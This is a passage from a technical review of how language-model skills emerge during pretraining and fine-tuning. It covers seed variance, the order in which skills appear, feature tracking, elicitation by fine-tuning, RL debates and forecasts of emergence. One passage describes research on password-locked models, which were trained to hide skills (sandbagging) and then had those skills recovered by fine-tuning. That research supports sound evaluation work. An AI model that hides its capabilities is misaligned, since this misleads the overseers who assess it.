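| Second | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Largest | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average climbs smoothly, although no individual network ever half-learns the skill. The most common score jumps between the second and third sizes, even though the chance of success rises by only 20 percentage points there. In the real experiment, with 200 seeds per size, the most common score also jumped while the average changed more gradually.

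Averages can also jump, as they did when the team trained networks to turn statements into questions. In "The dog that can swim will bark", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences favoured one or the other. When the share of sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10%, average accuracy on new questions jumped from near zero to about 80%. Some individual seeds still scored near 0%, while others scored between 80% and 100%.

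A network that scores 0% here is consistently applying the wrong rule. In another version, six-layer networks applied a rule more consistently than three-layer networks, which clustered around 70%. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

In the team's experiment with 80 copies of a language model, the losses on MMLU questions split into separate groups. The training losses formed one smooth cluster, so a run's training loss would not have shown which group it belonged to.

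Some of the models that failed in these studies might have succeeded with more training, such as a small Pythia model that hadn't learned to finish a string by step 143,000. More training is less likely to have helped the addition networks, which Zhao and colleagues trained until they had converged on numbers of familiar lengths.

### An order that models share

Although timing depends so much on luck, Liu and colleagues found that different models learn skills in a similar order. They used their 91 short tasks to compare ten models from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills generally coming before the combinations built from them, even though nobody arranged the training data that way.

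They dated each skill by the first checkpoint with accuracy above 80%. Copying and easy questions about pronouns came first, followed by capitalizing letters, changing word endings, and translating words. Harder reasoning and many of the combined tasks came last. They compared the order of skills in each pair of models using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the 45 pairs, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81.

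Shared failures account for some of this agreement, because all the tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place. Twelve of the combined tasks end with spelling a word backwards, and most models scored zero on these throughout. If two models failed only those 12 tasks and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, their correlation would still be about 0.34. The average of 0.81 is far higher, but any other tasks that both models failed would raise the 0.34 baseline.

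The result also depends on how one dates a skill. When the researchers used the point at which a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and the lowest was 0.08. They point out that a weak model can reach 80% of a poor best score very early. That's a fair reason to prefer the fixed threshold, but the stable order is then the order in which models become competent at skills, not necessarily the order in which they begin to learn them.

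The team then tried to predict a combined task's learning curve from the model's internal activity. For each task, they averaged the activity on prompts the model answered correctly. To predict the curve of a task they had left out, they combined the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar activity. The average squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. The typical error was between 7 and 20 percentage points of accuracy.

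A prediction can have a high squared correlation if its curve has the right shape, even if its level is wrong. When the researchers predicted from the simple tasks alone, the squared correlations usually fell only modestly, and for two models they rose. But the average error more than doubled, from about 11 points to 24. Much of the accuracy had come from other combined tasks, some of them nearly the same as the task being predicted. For example, the curve for translating Spanish into English capitals can help predict the curve for translating French into English capitals. The method also needs correct answers to the task it is predicting, so it can't be used while a model still fails that task every time.

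### How the order can be stable when the timing is not

Chance can change when a model learns each skill without changing the order much, provided the skills differ enough in difficulty. Suppose the typical learning times of many skills are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from step 1,000 to step 100,000, and chance can move each one earlier or later by up to a factor of two. A skill typically learned at step 2,000 will always come before one typically learned at step 20,000, but skills with typical times of 10,000 and 15,000 steps will often swap places. Across all the skills, the learning times in two runs would still have a correlation of about 0.9.

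The studies also measured different things. Baherwani and colleagues timed when models learned to answer single prompts, in models of up to 410 million parameters, where luck seems to matter most. Liu and colleagues averaged over many prompts for most tasks, in models of at least 410 million parameters. Their checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart, so many smaller differences in timing would not have shown up. The extra Pythia seeds fit both results, since average scores followed similar paths across seeds but individual answers differed. Some of the order may also be unavoidable. For example, an induction head cannot work until another head marks the previous tokens.

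### Following internal features

Researchers can also look for the internal changes behind these skills without choosing a task in advance. They can, for example, train a second network to describe a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. Each feature is a direction in the activity, and many respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. But as He and colleagues note, lists learned separately for each checkpoint are hard to match up because they contain partly different features.

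A crosscoder solves this by fitting one list to all the checkpoints together. It approximates a model's activity at checkpoint *t* as

activity(*t*) ≈ Σ *fᵢ* × *dᵢ*(*t*)

where *fᵢ* is how strongly feature *i* responds to the text and *dᵢ*(*t*) is its direction at that checkpoint. Because *fᵢ* is shared across checkpoints, the length of *dᵢ*(*t*) shows how strongly the feature is present at each one.

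Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked features across 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Most features began to form around step 1,000, some growing slowly and others appearing abruptly. The loss had fallen quickly before then, as the models learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. The features' similar timing may partly reflect the training schedule, since Pythia's learning rate stops rising at step 1,430.

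More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and features for continuing repeated patterns appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The second range is much later than when induction heads usually form. Perhaps a general copying circuit forms first and more specialised features develop afterwards, but the study doesn't test this.

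The team also linked features to subject-verb agreement. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen features disrupted the skill, and keeping only a few dozen restored it.

Internal changes can also continue after a score has stopped rising. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) found that Pythia 1B's accuracy on tests of subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Accuracy then stayed flat to the end of training, while features for specific word fragments gave way to features for broader grammatical classes. The rise took just over 1% of training, so it looks like a jump on a linear axis, but it looks like a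 long climb on a logarithmic axis because the number of tokens grew about thirtyfold.

Other recent studies disagree about the speed of these changes:

- Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report clear thresholds in both training time and model size for features tied to particular subjects.
- *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) found that models learn to predict which words can fill a verb's roles in distinct stages, and contrasts this with an earlier study that found gradual, parallel learning.
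- *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) used probes for who did what to whom. Their scores settled within the first 10 to 20 epochs and then stayed roughly flat, but the study tested only every fifth epoch, so it shows early learning better than sudden learning.
- *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) found both patterns in one model. Probes improved suddenly on distinctions that depend on a single word and gradually on those that depend on how several words fit together.

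The last result seems to conflict with the abrupt copying skills in Pythia, which also depend on several tokens. But the probes behind that result averaged the activity over all the words in a sentence, which discards most of the word-order information. They also summarised many sentences together, which could smooth out jumps on individual ones.

The closest parallels to hidden progress in small networks come from two studies that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes. Chen and colleagues trained a model to fill in missing words, and its attention began to follow grammatical structure during a sharp drop in loss, before its accuracy on a grammar test improved. Zucchet and colleagues found that circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, before it improved rapidly. According to the review, nobody has shown that the specific numbers from grokking experiments apply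 to large-scale pretraining, where models see far more data and repeat it much less.

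## What brief fine-tuning brings out of models that still score at chance

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on examples of a particular task. It can raise a model's score above chance when better prompts can't, and researchers have used this to predict when stronger models will succeed without the extra training. But it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one.

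### Moving the point of emergence

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K (school maths word problems), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With a few solved examples in the prompt, every 3-billion-parameter checkpoint scored at or near chance on all four, while the two larger models rose above chance by the end of training.

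They plotted accuracy against pretraining loss, because models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same. Accuracy stayed flat until the loss fell to a certain value and then climbed, so they fitted a bent line:

accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

Here *B* is the flat level, *A* is the slope of the climb, and *E* is the loss at the bend, which they call the point of emergence. Fine-tuned checkpoints followed the same shape, but the bend came at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models. More fine-tuning examples moved it further. The "emergence law" describes the shift:

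*E* = *k* × (ln *D*)^α + *C*

*D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the researchers fit *k*, α and *C* to the data. If α is 1, *k* is 0.05 and *C* is 1.8, the bend comes at a loss of 2.23 with 5,000 examples and 2.11 with 500. To forecast when prompting alone will work, the researchers set *D* to the number of examples in the prompt. With five examples, the bend comes at 1.88. A checkpoint with a loss of 2.0 would score at chance when prompted with five examples but beat chance after training on 500. Its developers could forecast that prompting would start to work at a loss of 1.88 before they had a model that good.

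Treating a prompt with five examples as training on five examples is a simplification made for convenience. On MMLU, adding five examples to the prompt did not noticeably move the bend. The forecasts hardly changed, though, when the researchers used somewhat different small numbers in the formula.

### How far ahead the forecasts worked

The researchers fitted the law using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and checked it against the larger models. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss at the bend. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed:

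| Task | Error using all the small checkpoints | Furthest successful forecast, in multiples of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 |

A forecast could be off by as much as 0.1 and still count as successful. That is a large error, since roughly doubling the model size in Meta's LLaMA 2 family, from 34 to 70 billion parameters, lowered the loss by only 0.075. Most of the errors with the full data were well below 0.1.

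The method failed abruptly when it had less information. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985, making the forecast useless. The choice of training examples also mattered. The researchers drew two random samples at each data size, and on CommonsenseQA, using only one set of samples gave an error of 0.035, while using only the other gave 1.557. On GSM8K, a failed forecast falls between two successful ones, and the figure of 3.9 uses the earlier success. Someone making a real forecast would not know whether it had failed.

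Snell and colleagues also made one forecast that nobody could check at the time. The LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The team fine-tuned all three available sizes, the minimum number of models for fitting a bent line, and predicted that LLaMA 2 would begin to succeed from a prompt at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty widened the range to 225 to 830 billion.

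### Drawing out a skill or teaching it

Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning surfaces a skill or speeds up its formation, and a forecast can work in either case. Changing the weights did seem to matter. Prefix tuning, which trains a short string of numbers to put in front of the prompt and leaves the weights alone, did not move the bend on MMLU. Fine-tuning that restricted the change in each table of weights to the simplest possible pattern moved it about as far as ordinary fine-tuning. That such a restricted change was enough suggests that much of what the skill requires was already in place, though even the simplest pattern involves thousands of adjustable numbers per table.

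The less fine-tuning a model needs to show a skill, the more likely it already had that skill. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide certain skills unless the prompt contained a password. They found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought the skills back without the password. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 200 bytes, which leaves little room to store a new skill.

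*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* turns this intuition into a measure called excess description length. For each training example, it takes the model's loss just before training on that example and subtracts the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum of these differences estimates how much generally useful information the model learned.

Two models might both start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and end at 0.5 bits. If one gets there after five examples, it absorbs about 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 bits. If the other improves steadily over 10,000 examples, it absorbs about 7,500 bits. The first looks like elicitation and the second like teaching. *Bits That Count* applied this measure to language models and found that a few bits from a single example could unlock a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

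Improvement after a small amount of fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. One example can rule out many possible rules, so a model that is ready to learn a skill quickly may look like one that already has it. Models also learn the format of the answers during fine-tuning. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%, and Snell and colleagues added a term to their formula for gains of this sort. Their experiments fall somewhere between bringing out an existing skill and teaching a new one, since the smallest useful training sets often had a few hundred examples, and on GSM8K each example came with a written solution.

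Improvement on tasks absent from the fine-tuning data is another sign of elicitation. In Greenblatt and Roger's models, training on one hidden skill could unlock others, even those with a different password. But Greenblatt and Roger knew the skills were there because they had hidden them. In an ordinary model, two tasks may improve together because the training taught a subskill that both require.

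Fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint on the same examples tests how much pretraining contributed. In Snell and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and GSM8K, fine-tuning lifted the later small checkpoints well above chance but left the earliest ones near it, so the examples alone were not enough. On CoLA, the full training set lifted even the earliest checkpoint they tried, so they would have needed still earlier ones to find where fine-tuning stopped working.

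An untrained network is a stricter comparison. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* used small networks to find the words in a sentence that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" One version kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only the word embeddings and a simple output layer. A second did the same with random layers, and a third trained everything. At the largest network size, the three versions scored 44.7, 26.1 and 65.8 out of 100. Pretraining therefore accounts for 18.6 of the 39.7 points that full fine-tuning gained over the random layers, or 47%. Across four sizes, this share fell from 60% to 47% as the networks grew, because full fine-tuning improved faster than the version with fixed pretrained layers.

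That share slightly overstates pretraining's contribution, because the embeddings could adapt to the task. We also can't tell from it whether the other 53% is new knowledge or old knowledge that a simple output layer could not extract. The comparison does show that a model's performance on a single task can be partly elicited and partly taught.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Fine-tuning on solved problems shows a model the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model instead writes its own attempts, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This method has made language models much better at maths and programming.

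Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether the trained models could solve any problems that their base models, which had only been pretrained, could not. They gave both versions up to hundreds of attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. On a 2024 contest, the base model could solve nearly every problem the trained model could.

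Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the answers. Of 25 school problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one valid solution. The researchers found the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by luck. They also checked whether the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from only two problems.

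Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, found a similar limit in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Even the smallest model usually chose the right steps for high-school problems but often made mistakes carrying them out. Reinforcement learning mainly reduced those mistakes. In the experiment they describe most fully, it enabled the model to solve two new problems in a subset of the training set and none in the test set. In an artificial task, however, reinforcement learning could go further when the model could try new actions and apply them to problems with a similar structure.

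These results fit the multiplication experiments described earlier, where reinforcement learning succeeded only if the model already gave some correct answers. But a model that solves fewer problems in total after training may still have learned something new, because it could learn to solve ten problems and lose the ability to solve twenty others.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training. A 7-billion-parameter model became able to solve some problems that its base version had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Most of the effort in standard training goes to problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds on one attempt in eight is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't meaningfully raise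 its chance of doing so, but can make its answers less varied. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts produced a model that solved more problems than its base on difficult benchmarks, with 256 attempts at each problem.

They take this as evidence of new reasoning ability, but the design leaves room for doubt. When all eight attempts fail, training has no correct solution to reinforce and can only make the failed attempts less likely. That makes other answers more likely, possibly including correct solutions that the base model would have written very rarely. A base model that fails 256 times could also have a success rate of about 1%. Their improved training method raised the score on the 2025 AIME contest from 53.3% to 63.3% with 256 attempts, a gain of only three of the contest's 30 problems. On two other hard benchmarks, the method roughly matched the base model.

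Outside help makes expansion easier to demonstrate. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's written solutions raised the base model's score at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines teaching with reinforcement learning. A teacher first guides the model on problems near or beyond its limit, and reinforcement learning then consolidates what it learned. This raised scores at both one and 256 attempts in three families of models. The teacher introduced the new methods, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings about reinforcement learning alone.

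Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the two sides. They argue that reinforcement learning stays close to what the base model already does, so the model improves quickly at easy skills and learns hard ones slowly. Prolonged training on hard problems can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't before, but it also causes forgetting. Forgetting can hide the gains in maths, but they show up in an unfamiliar subject, where the model has little to forget.

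Part of their evidence comes from small networks that classify handwritten digits. The researchers pretrained some networks on data in which certain digits were rare, then applied reinforcement learning. This reduced the range of images the networks could classify correctly at least once in repeated attempts, but did not reduce it for networks that started from random weights. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only ten possible answers. A network that guesses at random has an 88% chance of finding the right one within 20 attempts, so it can get a wide range of images right without any skill.

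By late 2026, researchers disagreed mostly about how much reinforcement learning adds beyond reliability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) traces improvements in arithmetic to a change in the model's final output probabilities, without a change in how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model the intended strategy on the training task, but that the model may switch to a brittle one on unfamiliar tasks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model loses as well as its final score, which would settle more than another comparison of total scores. The main experiments here used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger training runs at leading companies.

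### Agent tasks before instruction training

Fine-tuning every checkpoint is expensive and changes the model under test. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, avoid this with a method called ASAP, which gets base models to work as agents without changing their weights. An agent works through a task by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Agent software normally expects a model that can follow instructions in a chat, and base models have not had that training. ASAP presents the job as a document to continue:

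1. The document looks like a work log, with free-form notes and clearly marked commands and results.
2. It opens with the first three steps of another model's attempt at the same task. These may show relevant files, but the researchers checked that they did not reveal the solution.
3. The base model writes the next note and command, the software runs the command, and the result goes into the log.
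4. If the model repeats itself or submits without editing anything, it gets one short hint. A second lapse of the same kind ends the attempt.

The log's format greatly changed how one base model scored on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The model, which has 35 billion parameters, solved 4% of the tasks when the log was in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when it was in the format ASAP uses. The weights were the same, so the JSON test had missed most of what the model could do. The borrowed opening contributed less than the format, since the model still solved 24% without it.

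The team then tested nine checkpoints of its own 30-billion-parameter model, taken from five stages of pretraining. The first stage used general text. The second used higher-quality text, including instructions and questions with answers. The third added records resembling agents' work and quadrupled the length of text the model trained on, and the last two continued with even longer texts. At the end of the second stage, the model fixed 10.2% of the bugs in one attempt. It fixed 23.0% two thirds of the way through the third stage and 27.3% by its end, then 30.0% after the fourth stage and 30.7% after the fifth.

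Different behaviours improved at different times. During the second stage, the share of turns the software could read rose from 89% to 99%, and valid commands rose from 80% to 97%. The model had learned to operate the tools, but only 36% of its attempts produced a usable change to the code. In the third stage, that figure reached 64%. The model edited files and ran tests more often, and got stuck in loops less. The share of usable changes that fixed the bug also rose, from 28% to 43%.

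This looks like a model learning parts before the whole, but the big improvement coincided with both new training data that demonstrated the whole and training on longer texts, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also can't show how sudden the change was, because there is no checkpoint between the end of the second stage and a point two thirds of the way through the third.

ASAP also detected changes that barely showed in the team's usual benchmarks of knowledge, maths, reasoning and code. Over the last third of the third stage, the ASAP score rose by 4.4 points, while the average of those benchmarks rose by 0.1. In the fourth stage, the corresponding ASAP gain was only 1.1 points, or 44 of 4,000 attempts, which could be partly chance.

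As a check, the researchers fine-tuned four other base models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them with ordinary agent software. The ranking stayed the same, but the two weakest models gained about 12 points each and the two strongest about 3. Either ASAP had drawn out less of what the weaker models could do, or the weaker models had learned more from the 70,000 examples.

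## Forecasts of when a skill will appear, and how they did

Developers make two kinds of forecasts about when a skill will appear, and a method that does well at one can be useless for the other. They make the first kind before training a model, for example to predict whether a network ten times as large could write working programs, by extrapolating from finished models of different sizes. They make the second kind during a training run, for example to predict whether the model will pick up the skill in the next week, using the run's settings or changes inside the network as it trains.

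### From computation to loss, and from loss to a skill

A common way to forecast across model sizes has two steps. First, developers predict the large model's pretraining loss with a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller models. Its most widely used form is

loss = *F* + *a*/*p*^*m* + *b*/*d*^*n*

Here *p* is the number of parameters and *d* is the amount of training data, and researchers fit the other constants to their results. *F* is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. If developers divide their computation well between parameters and data, the loss above the floor shrinks as a power of the computation.

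The second step predicts the skill from the loss, using a threshold such as the loss below which MMLU scores began to climb in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du and colleagues. Forecasters expect the skill to appear when the predicted loss crosses that threshold.

Small errors in either step can change the predicted date a lot. Suppose the best model so far has a loss of 2.1, the threshold is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7. Suppose also that the gap between the loss and the floor is proportional to computation to the power −0.15. The gap has to fall from 0.4 to 0.3, which takes about 7 times as much computation. If the floor is really 1.8, it takes about 15 times as much. If the floor is 1.7 but the threshold is really 1.95, it takes about 23 times as much.

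The threshold normally comes from models that have already crossed it. A second developer can then use it to predict when its own model will gain a skill that the first developer's model already has. If no model has the skill, the curve has no bend from which to estimate the threshold. Snell and colleagues tried to get around this problem by fine-tuning weaker models.

### When equal loss means equal skill

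Forecasts of this kind assume that two models with the same loss have the same skills. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that supports this assumption for models pretrained on the same data. Such models do about equally well on benchmarks when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. Lourie and colleagues checked this by plotting accuracy on several easy benchmarks against loss for two versions of the transformer, and both versions fell on the same line.

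The condition matters because developers change their data all the time. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. With the same amount of computation, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Among openly available models from several developers, those with the same average loss on the researchers' test text also scored differently on MMLU and BBH.

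Average loss gives a comma the same weight as the decisive number in a calculation, so the researchers trained a small scoring component to weight each token separately, choosing the weights that best predicted benchmark scores. They used 550 text examples and more than 50 open models. The predictions had a mean squared error of around 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

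The weights come from fitting known benchmark scores, so the method needs models that differ on the benchmark. If every available model scored at chance, any set of weights would fit equally well. Loss is therefore a better guide to skills that some models already have than to skills that none have yet.

### How often extrapolation works

Loss is much easier to extrapolate than benchmark scores. According to Lourie and colleagues, their earlier paper *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On the others, scores may jump, get worse as models grow, or fall before they rise.

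Part of the trouble is that benchmark scores are noisy. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied 30 benchmarks to find out which ones give useful results at small sizes. They defined two quantities:

- **Signal** is the gap between the best and worst models on a benchmark, divided by the average score.
- **Noise** is how much one model's score varies over its last few checkpoints (the standard deviation), again divided by the average score.

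If 25 small models average 40% on a test, with scores from 30% to 50%, the signal is 0.5, which is the range divided by the average. If each model's score varies by about one point between checkpoints, the noise is 0.025 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. If the same models score between 23% and 27% on a harder four-choice test, the ratio is only 4, and 25 models that were all guessing would have about the same range of scores by chance.

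The researchers then used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model. They compared all 300 pairs of 25 datasets and counted how often the predictions were correct. Across benchmarks, this success rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

Choosing between two datasets is easier than forecasting a score, because it only requires ranking them correctly. Heineman and colleagues attempted to forecast scores by fitting scaling laws to small models and using them to predict how a 13-billion-parameter model would perform. On some benchmarks, including MMLU, the prediction was off by only 2% to 3% of the true score. Errors tended to be greater on benchmarks where the larger model's score was noisier, with a correlation of 0.65.

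Noise also limits how much credit a successful forecast deserves. On ARC Challenge, the scores of one model with a billion parameters varied by 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints. A forecast that comes within half a point of the final checkpoint's score might have missed by more than a point if training had stopped slightly earlier. Averaging scores over several checkpoints reduces the noise, as does replacing accuracy with a measure based on the model's probabilities.

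None of this helps forecast a skill that small models lack entirely. Developers can tell from a low signal-to-noise ratio that the small models' scores are uninformative, but not whether the skill will appear at the next size or never.

### Tuning, and the limits of small experiments

Even loss can be hard to extrapolate from very small models. Many researchers had concluded that scaling laws break down below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues think that the laws still hold there but that poorly chosen hyperparameters hide them. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), and small models are very sensitive to them.

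In one study, researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. The law was unreliable with 16 combinations, visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate with 256.

Good settings are rarer in smaller models, which explains much of this. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, so four random tries would find one 28% of the time and 16 tries would find one 73% of the time. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% of combinations came that close, so four tries would be enough 73% of the time. Making the same small number of tries at every size therefore tends to underrate the smallest models, which distorts the slope of the curve.

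Long extrapolations were unreliable even with careful tuning. The researchers fitted the law several times, each time using a fresh sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it, because their estimates of the floor varied widely. None of the models was close to the floor, which made it hard to estimate.

The result of one comparison in the paper, between two transformer designs, depended entirely on the assumed floor. Transformers contain layers that rescale the network's activity, and designers can put them before or after the main computation in each block. When the researchers let the two designs have different floors, they predicted that the "after" design would overtake the "before" design at sizes larger than any they had trained. When they assumed a common floor, they predicted that the "before" design would stay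 ahead. They preferred the "before" design because it did better at sizes close to those they had trained and was easier to tune. They also limited their advice to people who want to improve a model while keeping its data fixed, and said that researchers with that aim can rely on loss without predicting any particular skill.

### Dating induction heads before training starts

Forecasts within a single run have had their clearest success with induction heads, the attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two settings, both known before training begins, largely determine when these heads form. One is the batch size *B*, the number of passages the model sees at each step. The other is the context length *C*, the number of tokens in each passage.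 Their formula for the number of training steps is

steps = 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens in each batch, induction heads should begin to form at about step 2,800. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23%, but each step then uses twice as many tokens, so the model has read 55% more text by the time the heads begin to form.

Model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers repeated training with two more random seeds for six combinations of settings, and the timing changed little.

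A correlation that high, over such a wide range, still allows large errors for individual models. Pythia models train on 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens at each step, so the formula predicts that their induction heads will start forming near step 390. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examined five Pythia runs and found almost no sign of induction at step 512, though the heads were well developed by step 1,000. The prediction was therefore too early by at least 120 steps, or about a quarter of the true time.

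The formula predicts when induction heads will form, assuming they do, but whether they form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues saw none form when passages had 16 tokens or fewer. They then held passage length fixed and varied how many passages contained a repeated bigram, a pair of adjacent tokens that appears more than once. More repetition made the heads grow faster and stronger once they had started to form, but had no significant effect on when they started. With the least repetition, the heads never formed.

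Experiments with artificial text gave a rough boundary between data that produce induction heads and data that do not. The boundary depends on how often bigrams repeat and how reliably the same second token follows the same first one. Near the boundary, other properties of the text also matter, including how unevenly it uses its vocabulary.

Longer passages made the heads form in fewer steps here, but in more steps in Muşat and colleagues' simplified transformer. The difference may arise because the passages here are natural text, so a longer passage gives the model more tokens to learn from at each step and more repeated pairs.

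### An alarm during the run

A formula based on settings gives the same date for every run with those settings. Howe tried to forecast the differences between such runs. An induction head needs an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so the appearance of that earlier head might give advance warning of the induction head.

Howe trained 30 small transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language in which stretches of text repeat. Two measurements define the forecast:

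- **The alarm** sounds when the previous-token score in the first layer reaches 0.10. This score measures how much attention a head gives to the token just before the current one.
- **The skill has arrived** when the network's loss is at least 2 lower on the second copy of a random sequence than it would be without copying, at two tests in a row. A drop of 2 means that the typical probability of the right token is about seven times as high.

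The skill appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400, depending on the run. It appeared earlier in runs with earlier alarms, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Alarms came a median of 975 steps before the skill appeared, or about 15% of the training time up to that point.

A rule based on the training loss achieved the same correlation. Howe chose its threshold in hindsight to make the rule as strong as possible, but the median warning was still only 50 steps. In at least one run, the warning came 25 steps after the skill appeared. Even a rule that only detects each skill as it appears can have a nearly perfect correlation, so Howe argues that anyone who proposes a warning signal should also report how far in advance it warns.

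From the first 15 runs, Howe set a forecast window from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and then applied it to runs that had played no part in setting it. In three of the four tests, Howe fixed and published the rule before training the networks:

| Test | What was new | Forecast window | Runs inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining seeds | Only the random seed | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 |
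| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | The same | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | The same | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test | A different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

These results are good, but the samples are small. Even 10 out of 10 is compatible with a rule that works only 74% of the time. The original setting was also fairly easy to forecast, because the whole range of arrival times spans only 1,750 steps. Someone who knew that range could have forecast it before training began, far earlier than the alarm did. The alarm narrowed the window to 300 steps.

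### How much notice the alarm gives

The last test used a different form of forecast window because the original one had stopped working. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the skill 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so a forecast of "975 steps after the alarm" would have been more than 1,200 steps too early.

Across 80 runs with different settings, the alarm came at a fairly stable fraction of the time to emergence, typically 84.3%, with a range from 74% to 90%. Howe noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, then tested it on the five new runs in the last row of the table.

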